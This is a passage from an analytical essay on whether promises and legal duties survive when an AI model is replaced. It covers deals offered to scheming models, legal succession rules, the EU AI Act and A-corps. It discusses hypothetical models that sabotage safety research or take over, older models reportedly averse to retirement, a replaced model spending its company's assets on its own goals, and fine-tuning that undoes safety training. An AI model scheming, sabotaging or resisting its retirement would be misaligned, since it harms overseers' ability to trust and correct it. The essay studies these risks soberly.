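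None of this means that Anthropic has broken its promise. If I promise to store your piano, but you cared about the sheet music inside the stool, I have kept my word, though that may not comfort you much. A developer that wants its promise to reassure a model should find out what the model cares about before deciding what to promise.

### Asking the old version

Keeping the weights also lets a developer run a retired model again and ask whether it would release the developer from a promise, unlike the Russian's wife, who can't ask the young socialist whether he would release her. The developer therefore rarely needs to accept a successor's answer on the old model's behalf.

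If a developer restarts an old model to ask whether it will release the company from a promise, the model won't know what the promise was or why anyone made it unless the developer has kept the original conversation. Because a model's answers depend heavily on how the question is worded, a developer that wanted to escape a promise could also keep rewording the question until the model said yes. If the old model agreed in 30 of 100 runs, it would be hard to call that a release. It would be better for someone outside the company to write one neutral question in advance, attach the original conversation, and require agreement in nearly every run.

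A successor's consent is a poor substitute for its predecessor's, partly because the developer has shaped it. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, Starlight (2026) argues on behalf of Anima Labs, a research lab critical of current practice, that older Claude models are strongly averse to their own retirement and newer ones much less so. She suspects the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with the company. The essay is unfinished, and models' reports about themselves are weak evidence. But if the trend is real, asking Anthropic's newest model whether the company could delete Opus 4 would be like asking the middle-aged landowner about the young man's wishes after his wife had spent twenty years deliberately wearing down his ideals.

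Even if newer models are calmer about retirement for good reasons, such as a better understanding of what it involves, their calm is about their own retirement and doesn't release anyone from a promise to Opus 4.

### Paying a model for its help

Some AI safety researchers think developers should offer models payment in return for cooperation. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, by Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris, illustrates the idea with a story about schemers, which are roughly models that pursue their own goals while pretending to cooperate. In the story, a company in March 2028 uses a schemer called CoCo-Q, which is too weak to take over but quietly sabotages safety research when it can. In December the company deploys CoCo-R, a more capable schemer, and this eventually leads to an AI takeover. Stastny and colleagues think the company could have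 avoided this by paying CoCo-Q to reveal its misalignment, stop the sabotage and point out security holes.

Under one proposal, the company would donate money to a foundation, to be spent on that particular model's interests. Trustees would decide with the model how to spend it, perhaps on computing time or on a cause the model favours. Most of the money would stay in escrow until society was stable and better tools could show whether the model had kept its side of the deal, which many people doubt it would. By then the company would probably have retired the model, so the foundation might have to ensure that someone had stored the model's weights and important conversations.

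The payment has to go to the version that earned it. CoCo-Q's main alternative to helping the company is to help a later model that might share its goals or reward it. Stastny and colleagues think this is usually a bad bet for CoCo-Q, partly because two misaligned models probably won't want the same things. They add that developers could make shared goals less likely by varying how they train each generation. If CoCo-Q's reward went to CoCo-R, the company would be paying the model it had wanted protection from, and CoCo-Q would have had no reason to help. For the same reason, CoCo-R shouldn't be able to waive the payment or exchange it for something it prefers.

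Suppose a developer offers version 4 of a model $1 million for reporting security flaws, payable in five years, and version 12 is running when the money falls due. The result depends on the wording:

| What the developer promised version 4 | Who decides how to spend the money | Who can cancel or change the promise |
|---|---|---|
| "We will pay you" | Probably version 4, but version 12 might claim to be "you" | Unclear for the same reason |
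| "We will pay you and your successors" | Versions 4 to 12, in unknown shares | On Parfit's view, perhaps only version 4 |
| "We will pay whichever version is running" | Version 12 | Version 12 |
| "We will pay as version 4 directs, and no later version may change this" | Version 4 | Version 4, if the developer can still run it |

The third wording is a bad way to reward a past act, but it suits promises that go with a job. If a shop owner promises the model running the shop an hour each night to check the stock, the next model can reasonably give up that hour, because it now does the checking.

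The fourth wording is the best for rewards, though it needs a fallback. If version 4 chose a charity that has since closed, the trustees could run version 4 again and ask it to choose another. If they can't run it, they could choose the most similar charity, as an executor might.

The promise should also identify version 4 by its exact weights, not just by the product's name. Stastny and colleagues suggest training a model on documents about its deal so that it remembers the deal in every conversation. If a developer reused those documents to train version 5, that model might believe it had made the deal itself. Stastny and colleagues expect some later models to offer deals they can't carry out because those models have read about earlier deals. A later model could just as sincerely claim a reward owed to an earlier one.

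### Whether a model can believe the offer

Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* discusses why a model would trust any such promise. Developers control what a model remembers and sees, and they routinely test models in invented situations. A model offered money to admit that it is misaligned could reasonably suspect that the offer is another test.

The post makes three proposals. Developers could refuse to deceive models about deals, even in experiments. They could choose a special phrase, block other people from sending it to the model, and never lie to a model when the phrase is present. Or they could promise to compensate any model that harms its own interests to help them, so that it doesn't regret helping even if they misled it at the time. The post accepts that this compensation must have a limit, since no company could repay a model for giving up an 80% chance of taking over the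 world.

The compensation proposal offers the most to a retired model because the model doesn't need to have negotiated anything. The post recommends saving the weights, and ideally the conversations too, so that people can work out later which AIs deserve what. If the records are missing, they could run the old model in many realistic situations and pay it according to how often it is willing to help. A model could then receive compensation for a good deed that nobody can trace. But the payment would go to the weights as a whole, even though only the instance in a single conversation made the sacrifice.

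The post also proposes that developers should be able to tell one copy of a model that another copy has made a deal, and ask it to do its part because the two share the same goals. A footnote in the post raises a doubt even about this case, since a model with one set of instructions may not be happy for a copy with very different instructions to speak for it. The argument is much weaker for a successor, which may not share the goals at all. If a developer told version 5 "you agreed to this", it would probably be saying something false in the situation where the post calls for honesty. It could instead say that version 4 agreed and ask whether version 5 would like to agree too. Version 5 could then bargain freely over its own help without affecting what the developer owes version 4.

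A developer has a reason to pay version 4 what it promised even if version 4 never finds out. Version 5 may learn from public discussion in its training data whether the company paid, which would be some of its best evidence about its own offer. The record so far is mixed. The post criticises an earlier experiment, part of research on "sleeper agents", in which a model confessed and the researchers didn't follow through. It praises Ryan Greenblatt, who offered a version of Claude a deal to reveal its misalignment, for keeping the main commitments, though some of what Claude had read about its situation was false.

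### A person who holds the claim

A model can't sue a developer that refuses to pay. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) suggests that the developer sign contracts with several people whom the model trusts, an idea that came out of a discussion with the law professor Gabriel Weil. The developer agrees to pay each person if the model turns out to have behaved well and would spend the money acceptably. In return, each person agrees to recommend publicly that AIs work for the developer. Each person also promises the model that they will spend the money as it asks.

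A court can enforce the first promise, because it is an ordinary contract between a company and a person. The second depends on the person's honesty, which Nardo now thinks would provide most of the scheme's credibility. Having several claim-holders, preferably in different countries, would therefore reduce the model's risk. If each of five people has an 80% chance of keeping the promise, independently of the others, the model's expected payment is 80% of the money, the same as with one person. But its chance of receiving nothing falls from 20% to about 0.03%.

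Replacing the model doesn't change the contracts, but it leaves each claim-holder in roughly the position of the wife in Parfit's story of the Russian nobleman. The claim-holder has promised to use a legal power as someone asked, and a later version now asks for something else. Nardo's claim-holders promise to spend the money "as the AIs request", and after a few releases "the AIs" could mean the model that did the work or the one now running. Nardo agreed with a commenter that current AIs are nothing like agents whose identity and intentions persist for years, so this confusion is likely.

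If the payment is a reward, the claim-holder should follow the wishes of the version that earned it. Before the developer retires that version, she can ask it to write down its wishes, what she should do if they become impossible to carry out, and whether any later version may change them. Without such a record, she shouldn't treat a later version's request as binding, though she might reasonably use it as a clue to what the earlier version would have wanted.

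The claim-holder is also a risk, because she can legally release the developer from its obligation, whatever she has promised the model. A commenter asked Nardo what would stop the developer from quietly settling with her. Another suggested that the developer put the money in escrow at the start, and that the people who judge whether the model kept its side of the deal shouldn't also receive the money. That would protect a retired model better, since nobody would gain by deciding it had earned nothing.

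Beck's point about the wife's own change also applies here, because a claim-holder may lose interest over the years, or die. This is less of a problem if there are several claim-holders or the wait is short. Nardo is willing to have people make small payments early to establish a record, such as giving $100 to a malaria charity at Claude's request.

For a promise as small as Rosa's, the best protection is to ask early. If she had asked the old model to name its charity on the day it found the mistake, she could have paid the $500 in spring without consulting anyone. If she forgot, the chain may still be able to run the old model and ask it, with her original message attached. If that is impossible, she could look through the old model's emails for any cause it mentioned, and otherwise choose a charity herself. She may ask the new model for suggestions, but it didn't find the mistake and can't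 release her from paying the $500.

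## Legal arrangements that keep duties in force when the model changes

Companies and states, like AI models, get replaced, and people who dealt with the old one want to know what the new one owes them. To answer this, lawyers usually look first at who relied on the commitment, who agreed to it, and who now has the money, rather than at whether the new company or state is really the same as the old one.

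### When one company replaces another

Suppose a bakery owes a flour mill $40,000 when a rival takes over its business. If the rival buys the bakery's shares, the bakery remains the same legal person and still owes the money. If the two companies merge, the merged company owes it. But if the rival buys only assets, such as the ovens, the vans and the name, then under the usual American rule it takes on none of the bakery's debts.

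A company that buys another company's assets does not usually take on its debts, but American courts make four exceptions. The buyer owes the debts if it agreed to take them on, if the sale is in effect a merger, if the buyer is a mere continuation of the seller (usually with the same owners and directors), or if the parties arranged the sale to cheat creditors.

The rule protects buyers, who would pay much less for used ovens if unknown debts came with them. It is usually fair to the mill too, because the mill can collect from the money the bakery got for the ovens. Most exceptions cover cases where these reasons don't apply. If the bakery's owners took shares in the rival instead of cash and then closed the bakery, there is no money left for the mill to collect. If they sold the ovens to a new company that they also own, the buyer isn't an outsider who needs protection.

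A buyer that keeps the bakery's staff, recipes and customers has strong links to it, in something like Parfit's sense, but under the traditional rule those links alone don't make the buyer liable. The Supreme Court of California went further in *Ray v. Alad Corporation* (1977). Ray fell from a defective ladder whose maker had sold its business and dissolved. The buyer still made the same ladders under the same name with the same staff. The court held the buyer liable, partly because the sale left Ray with nobody else to sue and partly because the buyer was profiting from the old firm's good name. Most other states have not followed California.

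When a developer replaces its own model, no sale takes place, and the developer keeps the duties it already had. The harder case is when a developer sells a chatbot's weights and name to another firm and then closes. The chatbot would keep its name and its faults, but under the usual rule, someone it harmed before the sale might have nobody to sue.

### When one state replaces another

International lawyers also speak of a "clean slate" for newly independent states, which are roughly former colonies. Under the 1978 Vienna Convention on Succession of States in respect of Treaties, such a state isn't bound by a treaty just because its former ruler applied the treaty to its territory. It can join most treaties among many states by sending a notification. A treaty with one other state continues only if both states agree, which they can do by acting as though it were in force.

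The Convention has nearly the opposite rule for a state that breaks apart. Treaties that covered the whole of the old state generally bind each of the new ones. Few states have joined the Convention, and practice has varied. The rules differ because the clean slate protects people who had no say in the promises a colonial power made about them, while continuity protects the other countries that made treaties, which could otherwise lose them whenever a treaty partner broke up.

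Some duties attach to a place and pass to whoever takes it over. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia signed a treaty to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary later abandoned the work, and when Czechoslovakia split at the end of 1992, Hungary argued that the treaty had ended too. In 1997 the International Court of Justice held that the treaty had created rights and duties attached to that stretch of the river, so they passed to Slovakia. The court didn't have to decide whether every treaty passes to every part of a divided state.

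Promises and debts need different rules when one party splits into several. The Czech Republic and Slovakia could both promise to respect a treaty against nuclear testing without making anyone worse off. But if both had owed all of the old federation's debt, its creditors would have been paid twice, so the two countries split its assets and debts roughly two to one, in line with their populations. Likewise, each of a model's successors can keep its customers' secrets, but someone the model harmed should be compensated only once.

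A successor model is like a former colony in that nobody asked it about its predecessor's promises. But former colonies get a clean slate because their people have an interest in governing themselves, and that reason doesn't apply to a model with no such interest. If a model does have one, that might excuse the model, but not the company that deployed both versions and made the promises through them.

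### When a modified model is still the same model

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, roughly the company that develops it and puts it on the market. Providers must document the model, summarise its training data and have a copyright policy. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess serious risks and report incidents. To apply these duties, regulators need to know when a changed model is a new one.

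Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), whether duties stay in force when a model changes depends mainly on who made the change. According to Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025), the central concept seems to be the large pre-training run, the first and usually most expensive stage of training. Anything the provider does to the model after that is part of the same model's lifecycle. The duties begin with that run and, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains, extend to changes made after release.

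Product names don't determine whether these models count as new. If Google made Gemini 3.1 Pro by training Gemini 3 Pro further, as its model card suggests, the two probably count as one model. Gemini 3 Pro would count as new, since Google says it is not a modification of an earlier model.

A company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens when the modification uses more than one-third of the compute (the number of arithmetic operations) used to train the original model. Outsiders often don't know that number, in which case the threshold is one-third of 10²³ operations, or one-third of 10²⁵ for models that pose systemic risks.

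Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations and later uses another 3 × 10²⁵ to improve it. The developer still has one model. If a different company used the same 3 × 10²⁵ operations to modify the same weights, it would pass the threshold of 2 × 10²⁵ and become the provider of a new model, even though the resulting weights could be identical. The rule therefore depends on which company is in a position to carry out the duties, not on what the model is like, and it is a sensible way to identify that company.

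The modifier's duties are also limited to the modification itself, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final guidelines. But a company that takes on a systemic-risk model has to meet all the duties for such models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

Compute is a crude measure of how much a model has changed. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples undid training that had removed harmful abilities from a model. A company could do this with a tiny fraction of the threshold compute and release a model far more dangerous than the original. The Commission has some discretion, because the threshold is only indicative. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that whether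 a change is significant depends on the case.

The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines also don't apply to EU liability law, so a developer can't argue that it owes a victim nothing on the grounds that the Commission would consider its current model a new one.

### Updates and withdrawn versions

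The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for certain kinds of damage from defective products even if they took care.

Under the 1985 directive, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product left its hands. That defence suits products that don't change after sale better than it suits chatbots. Under the new directive, a manufacturer can't use this defence if the defect comes from a software update within its control, or from the lack of an update that the product needed to stay safe. The new directive doesn't oblige anyone to provide updates, but a developer that could have fixed a dangerous model and didn't may have to pay for the harm.

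Suppose a company releases a health chatbot in January 2027 and replaces its model in March 2028. If the new model recommends a dangerous dose to a patient in June, the company can't defend itself by arguing that the chatbot was safe when it went on sale. Withdrawing the old model also doesn't excuse the company for a dangerous dose that model recommended in February. The patient has three years to sue from when she knows, or should know, of the harm, the defect and who is responsible. Whenever she learns of these, her right to sue normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, or up to 25 years after for injuries that take a long time to appear. If the change of model counts as a substantial modification, a new ten-year period starts for the modified chatbot.

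Under the directive, a product is not defective merely because a better one exists, even if the better one is an update to the same product. Under such a rule, OpenAI's remark that its newer models handle urgent situations better would be neither an admission that the old model was defective nor an excuse if it was. The old model would be judged by whether it was as safe as people were entitled to expect.

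The directive wouldn't help a business that lost a good supply contract when a model changed. It compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury, property damage and loss of data. It excludes property used only for work.

A developer also needs to keep records of a version it has withdrawn. Under the new directive, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company does not. For a chatbot, the most useful evidence is probably the weights, its instructions at the time and the conversation log. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to keep old versions of a model's documentation for ten years after the model's release. Documentation is a poor substitute for the model itself, though, so developers have good reason to keep the weights for at least as long as anyone can sue.

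People who still use the old version have some rights too. Under the EU's 2019 directive on digital content, a trader can change a digital service for reasons other than keeping it in working order only if the contract allows this and gives a valid reason. The trader must tell consumers about the change. If it makes the service more than slightly worse for a consumer, she can cancel free of charge within 30 days, unless the trader lets her keep the unchanged version at no extra cost. Someone who relies on a particular chatbot might value continued access to the old model more than the right to cancel, but the directive doesn't require any company to keep an old model running.

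### The algorithmic corporation

Under all these rules, somebody other than the model carries the duty. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib think this will become harder as AI agents act with less supervision, and they propose a new legal form that a changing collection of AIs would run.

The paper begins with a story set in 2030. You ask your AI assistant to speed up your home internet. It makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model, and brings in some cheap open-source agents. Three months later the FBI comes to your door because your network has been using a defence contractor's network. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the copy that approved the change.

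According to Arbel and colleagues, the law needs two kinds of identification for AI. *Thin identity* ties each AI action to a human who can answer for it, much as banks have to know who their customers are. *Thick identity* identifies the AI agent itself, a unit with stable and coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on whatever made the decision. Penalizing anything else won't deter the agent, just as blaming Anna for her twin Betty's misconduct won't deter Betty.

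Their solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp. Suppose one of them runs a laundry, and a hotel wants it to wash 2,000 kilograms of linen a month for four years at $2 a kilogram. The arrangement would work roughly like this:

1. A person registers the A-corp and appears in a public registry as its owner. A change of owner takes effect only once the registry records it. This provides thin identity.
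2. The owner gives a managing AI a private key, which works as a digital signature. The registry holds the matching public key, so anyone can check within a fraction of a second that a message really comes from the A-corp.
3. The managing AI can give other AIs limited permissions. One might be able to read the delivery schedule but spend nothing, while another can buy detergent for up to $100.
4. The A-corp owns the washing machines and a bank account, makes contracts, and can sue and be sued in its own name.
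5. When the manager signs the hotel's contract with the key, the A-corp has agreed to it. It can't later argue that some AI within it exceeded its authority.

Thick identity is supposed to result from the A-corp's ownership of property. The managing AI needs money and computing power to achieve its goals, whatever they are, so it has a reason to share control only with AIs whose goals it trusts. A-corps that share control carelessly will waste their assets and fail. Over time, the survivors should behave like single agents with consistent goals, without anyone having to look inside the models to find out which belong together.

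Arbel and colleagues say that an A-corp's commitments remain in force when the AI instance that made them shuts down. They mention an agent that receives new weights only as a puzzle about identity, but their reasoning applies to that case too. If the owner replaces the laundry's managing model after a year, the new model receives a key to the same A-corp, which still owns the machines and still owes the hotel three years of washing. An ordinary corporation also persists after all its shareholders, managers and employees have changed.

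The registry could also state what each AI has authority to do. In one of Arbel and colleagues' examples, an agent can commit its A-corp to obligations of up to $10,000. The hotel's contract is worth $192,000, so if the laundry's manager had that limit, its signature would fail the check, and the hotel would find out before selling its own washing machines. Listing these limits would avoid many disputes about whether a company had authorised its chatbot to make a promise.

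A change of model weakens the argument for thick identity, which assumes that the AI holding the key chooses whom to trust with it. In an upgrade, the owner or the developer chooses. The duties survive the change, but the new model may have different goals. If the old model expects this, it also has less reason to protect the A-corp's assets in its last few weeks, and might spend them on its own goals while it can. The owner could reduce this risk by withdrawing the old model's power to make large payments before announcing the change.

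The hotel should also check how much the A-corp owns, because Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, under which the owner normally risks only what she has put in. If the laundry drops the hotel after a year and the next cheapest laundry charges $3 a kilogram, the hotel loses $2,000 a month for 36 months, or $72,000. If the A-corp has only $50,000, the hotel will probably be $22,000 short, and the owner might also have taken money out as dividends. Courts can make owners pay personally when a company has too little capital or serves as a cover for fraud, and Arbel and colleagues want courts to do so aggressively for A-corps. The hotel would still be safer with a promise from an ordinary company that has plenty of assets.

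No such registry exists yet, and current corporate law is an obstacle. Delaware, for example, requires company directors to be human. Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations governed partly by software, and Arbel and colleagues regard their proposal as a modest step beyond this. They think businesses will adopt A-corps voluntarily in some areas, but that the law will eventually have to require them for AIs that deal with the public, since a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car, for example, has no chance to check its registration first.

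### Identifiers that need renewing

Another approach gives an AI agent an identifier but no property. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) includes a companion report on managing AI agents, which recommends unique identifiers along with credentials that are limited in scope and time. The report also says that developers should announce material changes to a model, such as fine-tuning or a capability upgrade, and that deployers should have an agent's credentials reconfirmed when its model changes. These recommendations are not binding.

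Renewal works better if the credential lapses with the model but the identifier does not. The new version then keeps its predecessor's record but has to show again that it can be trusted with the same powers. If the identifier also lapses, the new version starts with no visible past, and the old version's customers might have trouble showing whom they dealt with. Some technical proposals already keep the identifier. In *SMCP* (2026), a proposed security standard for connecting agents to tools, a significantly changed agent keeps its identity code while the registry updates its details and may issue new credentials.

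*Anumati* (2026), a proposal for recording which terms an agent has accepted, distinguishes a change of model from a change of principal, the person or organisation behind the agent. Its records are tied to an identifier for the principal, so a new instance with the same identifier inherits them. Nobody can delete old entries. Each record also contains a fingerprint of the agent, which the system computes from its model, tools and settings. If the fingerprint changes, the agent must reassess all the terms it accepted, whereas a new principal must give consent from the beginning.

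China has a working system for identifying AI agents. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) reports that the national internet registry, CNNIC, issues agents' identifiers and looks them up on request. The system is meant to let agents act anonymously while the state can still trace them, though the state must go through two agencies to do so. This provides something close to thin identity. The drawback is that a registry that lets a victim find the person responsible also lets a government find them.

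An identifier does not give an agent any money. If an agent with a perfect identifier breaks the laundry contract, the hotel learns whom to sue but has no claim on the agent itself. Identifiers are cheaper and easier to introduce than A-corps, and they are enough wherever a solvent person or company is responsible for the agent.

### Escaping duties with a new name

A developer in trouble might withdraw a model, release nearly the same weights under a new name and say that the model responsible is gone. This wouldn't work under any of the arrangements described so far, because the Product Liability Directive places liability on the manufacturer, the Commission's guidelines don't depend on a model's name, and a renamed model would still use the same A-corp's key. It would work if duties were tied to the name of the model version, which is a strong reason not to tie them to it.

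The more serious version of this trick is to replace the party that owes the duty. An owner could close one A-corp and open another with the same machines and the same AI manager. Companies have long done this, and the exceptions for mere continuation and fraud address it. Courts would find an A-corp easier to examine than most companies, because its registry entry shows who owns it and its signed records show where the money went. Anonymous identifiers are more vulnerable, because an owner with a bad record could apply for a new one unless the registry links all of an owner's agents.

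Sometimes a developer benefits from claiming that a new model is the same as an old one. Under the AI Act, providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. A provider might hope to get this extra time for its latest release by describing it as further development of an older model. Clifford Chance thinks that another company that significantly changes one of these older models does not get the extra time. Regulators should therefore be suspicious both when a developer claims a model is the same and when it claims a model is new. It helps to set the test before anyone knows which answer would benefit the developer.

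### Whether advanced AIs would keep agreements

Some writers think no agreement with a sufficiently advanced AI is worth having. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recommends refusing a young AI that offers humanity a share of the universe in return for being allowed to grow into a superintelligence.

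A superintelligence might not keep its promises, for two reasons. First, it probably wouldn't value promise-keeping for its own sake. Humans sometimes keep promises when it doesn't benefit them, but according to the essay, that is because we evolved in small groups where a reputation for honesty was valuable. Second, it would have nothing to fear from breaking its word. Similarly, Europeans broke many treaties with Native Americans once the tribes could no longer resist.

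The young AI might be sincere, but it could still be wrong about what it will want later, and people can't tell whether it is lying. Software can solve this problem in principle. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote a program called FairBot for a game in which each player does better by betraying the other. FairBot cooperates only if it can prove from the other program's code that the other will cooperate with it, and two FairBots do cooperate. People can't read an AI's weights that way, let alone the weights of the AI it will become.

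The essay adds that the smarter version should count as a different person, whom the weaker one can't necessarily bind, just as most adults don't feel obliged to keep promises they made when they were four. This is close to Parfit's clean slate, and the law partly supports this view, since adults can usually cancel contracts they made as children. But people who make contracts with children know this and ask for a parent's signature, as when a landlord has a seventeen-year-old student's mother guarantee the rent.

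Arbel and colleagues respond to the related worry that an AI might behave well only until it is strong enough not to. They argue that A-corps would keep an AI's wealth where courts can see and confiscate it, and would give AIs a lawful way to pursue their goals, which makes breaking the law less attractive. Other A-corps that profit from trade would also have a reason to help stop any A-corp that turned against the system.

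These replies work as long as the courts are stronger than the AI. Suppose the laundry's new manager could earn an extra $72,000 by dropping the hotel for a better customer. If it has a 90% chance of having to pay $72,000 in damages, and would also lose $20,000 of business from customers who hear about it, breaking the contract costs it $84,800 on average, so it does better to keep the contract. If the chance of having to pay falls to 10% and it no longer needs customers, breaking the contract costs only $7,200, far less than it would gain. The laundry's legal form doesn't change that second result, so the essay is right on this point.

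It is a reason not to rely on contracts to control a superintelligence, but people can still use them for an agent that runs a laundry or buys coffee. It also suggests that when people bargain with an AI that might one day be beyond the reach of courts, the AI should do its part first. For example, it could reveal a security flaw now in exchange for a later payment.

### Property and power

Successful A-corps will grow, and together they might come to own a large part of the economy. Arbel and colleagues accept this, but point out that if AI does much of the work, the profits might otherwise go to the few companies that own the models. Governments could tax A-corps and share the proceeds with people who lose their jobs. They could also ban A-corps from critical sectors, or let them grow only after a long record of good conduct.

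This reply assumes voters will stay in charge of the rules. Wealthy companies already lobby governments, and A-corps would have the same means and might be more patient. Human ownership gives some protection, since the owner can wind up the A-corp and take its assets, but an owner making a lot of money from it has little reason to.

Duties can stay in force without AI control of property. An ordinary company with human managers also survives a change of model, and it can own the machines and be obliged to do the washing. A-corps add a way to influence an AI directly when no human could reasonably have prevented the harm. It would be sensible to try them first where that need is greatest, with limits on how much each can own, and to leave long-term promises to ordinary companies in the meantime.

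### Clauses for a long agreement

The hotel can write most of the protection into the contract without waiting for new laws. The most important clause names a person or company that is responsible for the washing whichever model is running. If the other party is an A-corp or a newly formed company with few assets, the hotel should ask the owner for a guarantee. The clause should also bind the company, up to a stated amount, to whatever the agent agrees about collection times, prices or notice. Otherwise the parties may argue about whether the model or the firm was responsible for a promise in an email, as the airline in *Moffatt* tried to do.

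A second clause should require notice of a change of model, perhaps 30 days in advance. The laundry can give notice only of changes it knows about, so it should use a fixed version where the model's developer offers one and pass on the developer's announcements. The clause should define "change" to cover more than a new version number. A fingerprint like the one in *Anumati* would also detect new instructions or tools, but it would not detect that a developer had altered a model without changing its identifier. The hotel might accept small changes without notice, but a bank would probably want notice of all of them.

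Retesting gives the hotel information that the notice can't. Kang and colleagues found that the same files can produce different conduct on different models, so the test should run the new model with the laundry's actual records and instructions. It should focus on the situations that matter to the hotel. For example, the laundry could simulate several hundred busy weeks in which a larger customer offers extra money for the hotel's slot, and report how often the agent gives the slot away. The contract should set the acceptable rate and require a test every six months, even if nobody has announced a change. If the new model fails, a person at the laundry should approve its schedules until it passes.

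Finally, the hotel needs a right to end the contract if the new model fails the test or the laundry changes models without notice. Only the hotel should have this right, because otherwise the laundry could get out of a bad contract by installing an update. The right is worth little, however, to a hotel that sold its own machines because it had a four-year contract. If new machines would cost $60,000, the contract could require the laundry to pay that amount less $1,250 for each month it has served. After a year the hotel would receive $45,000, which would make leaving practical and give the laundry a good reason to test the new model before switching.
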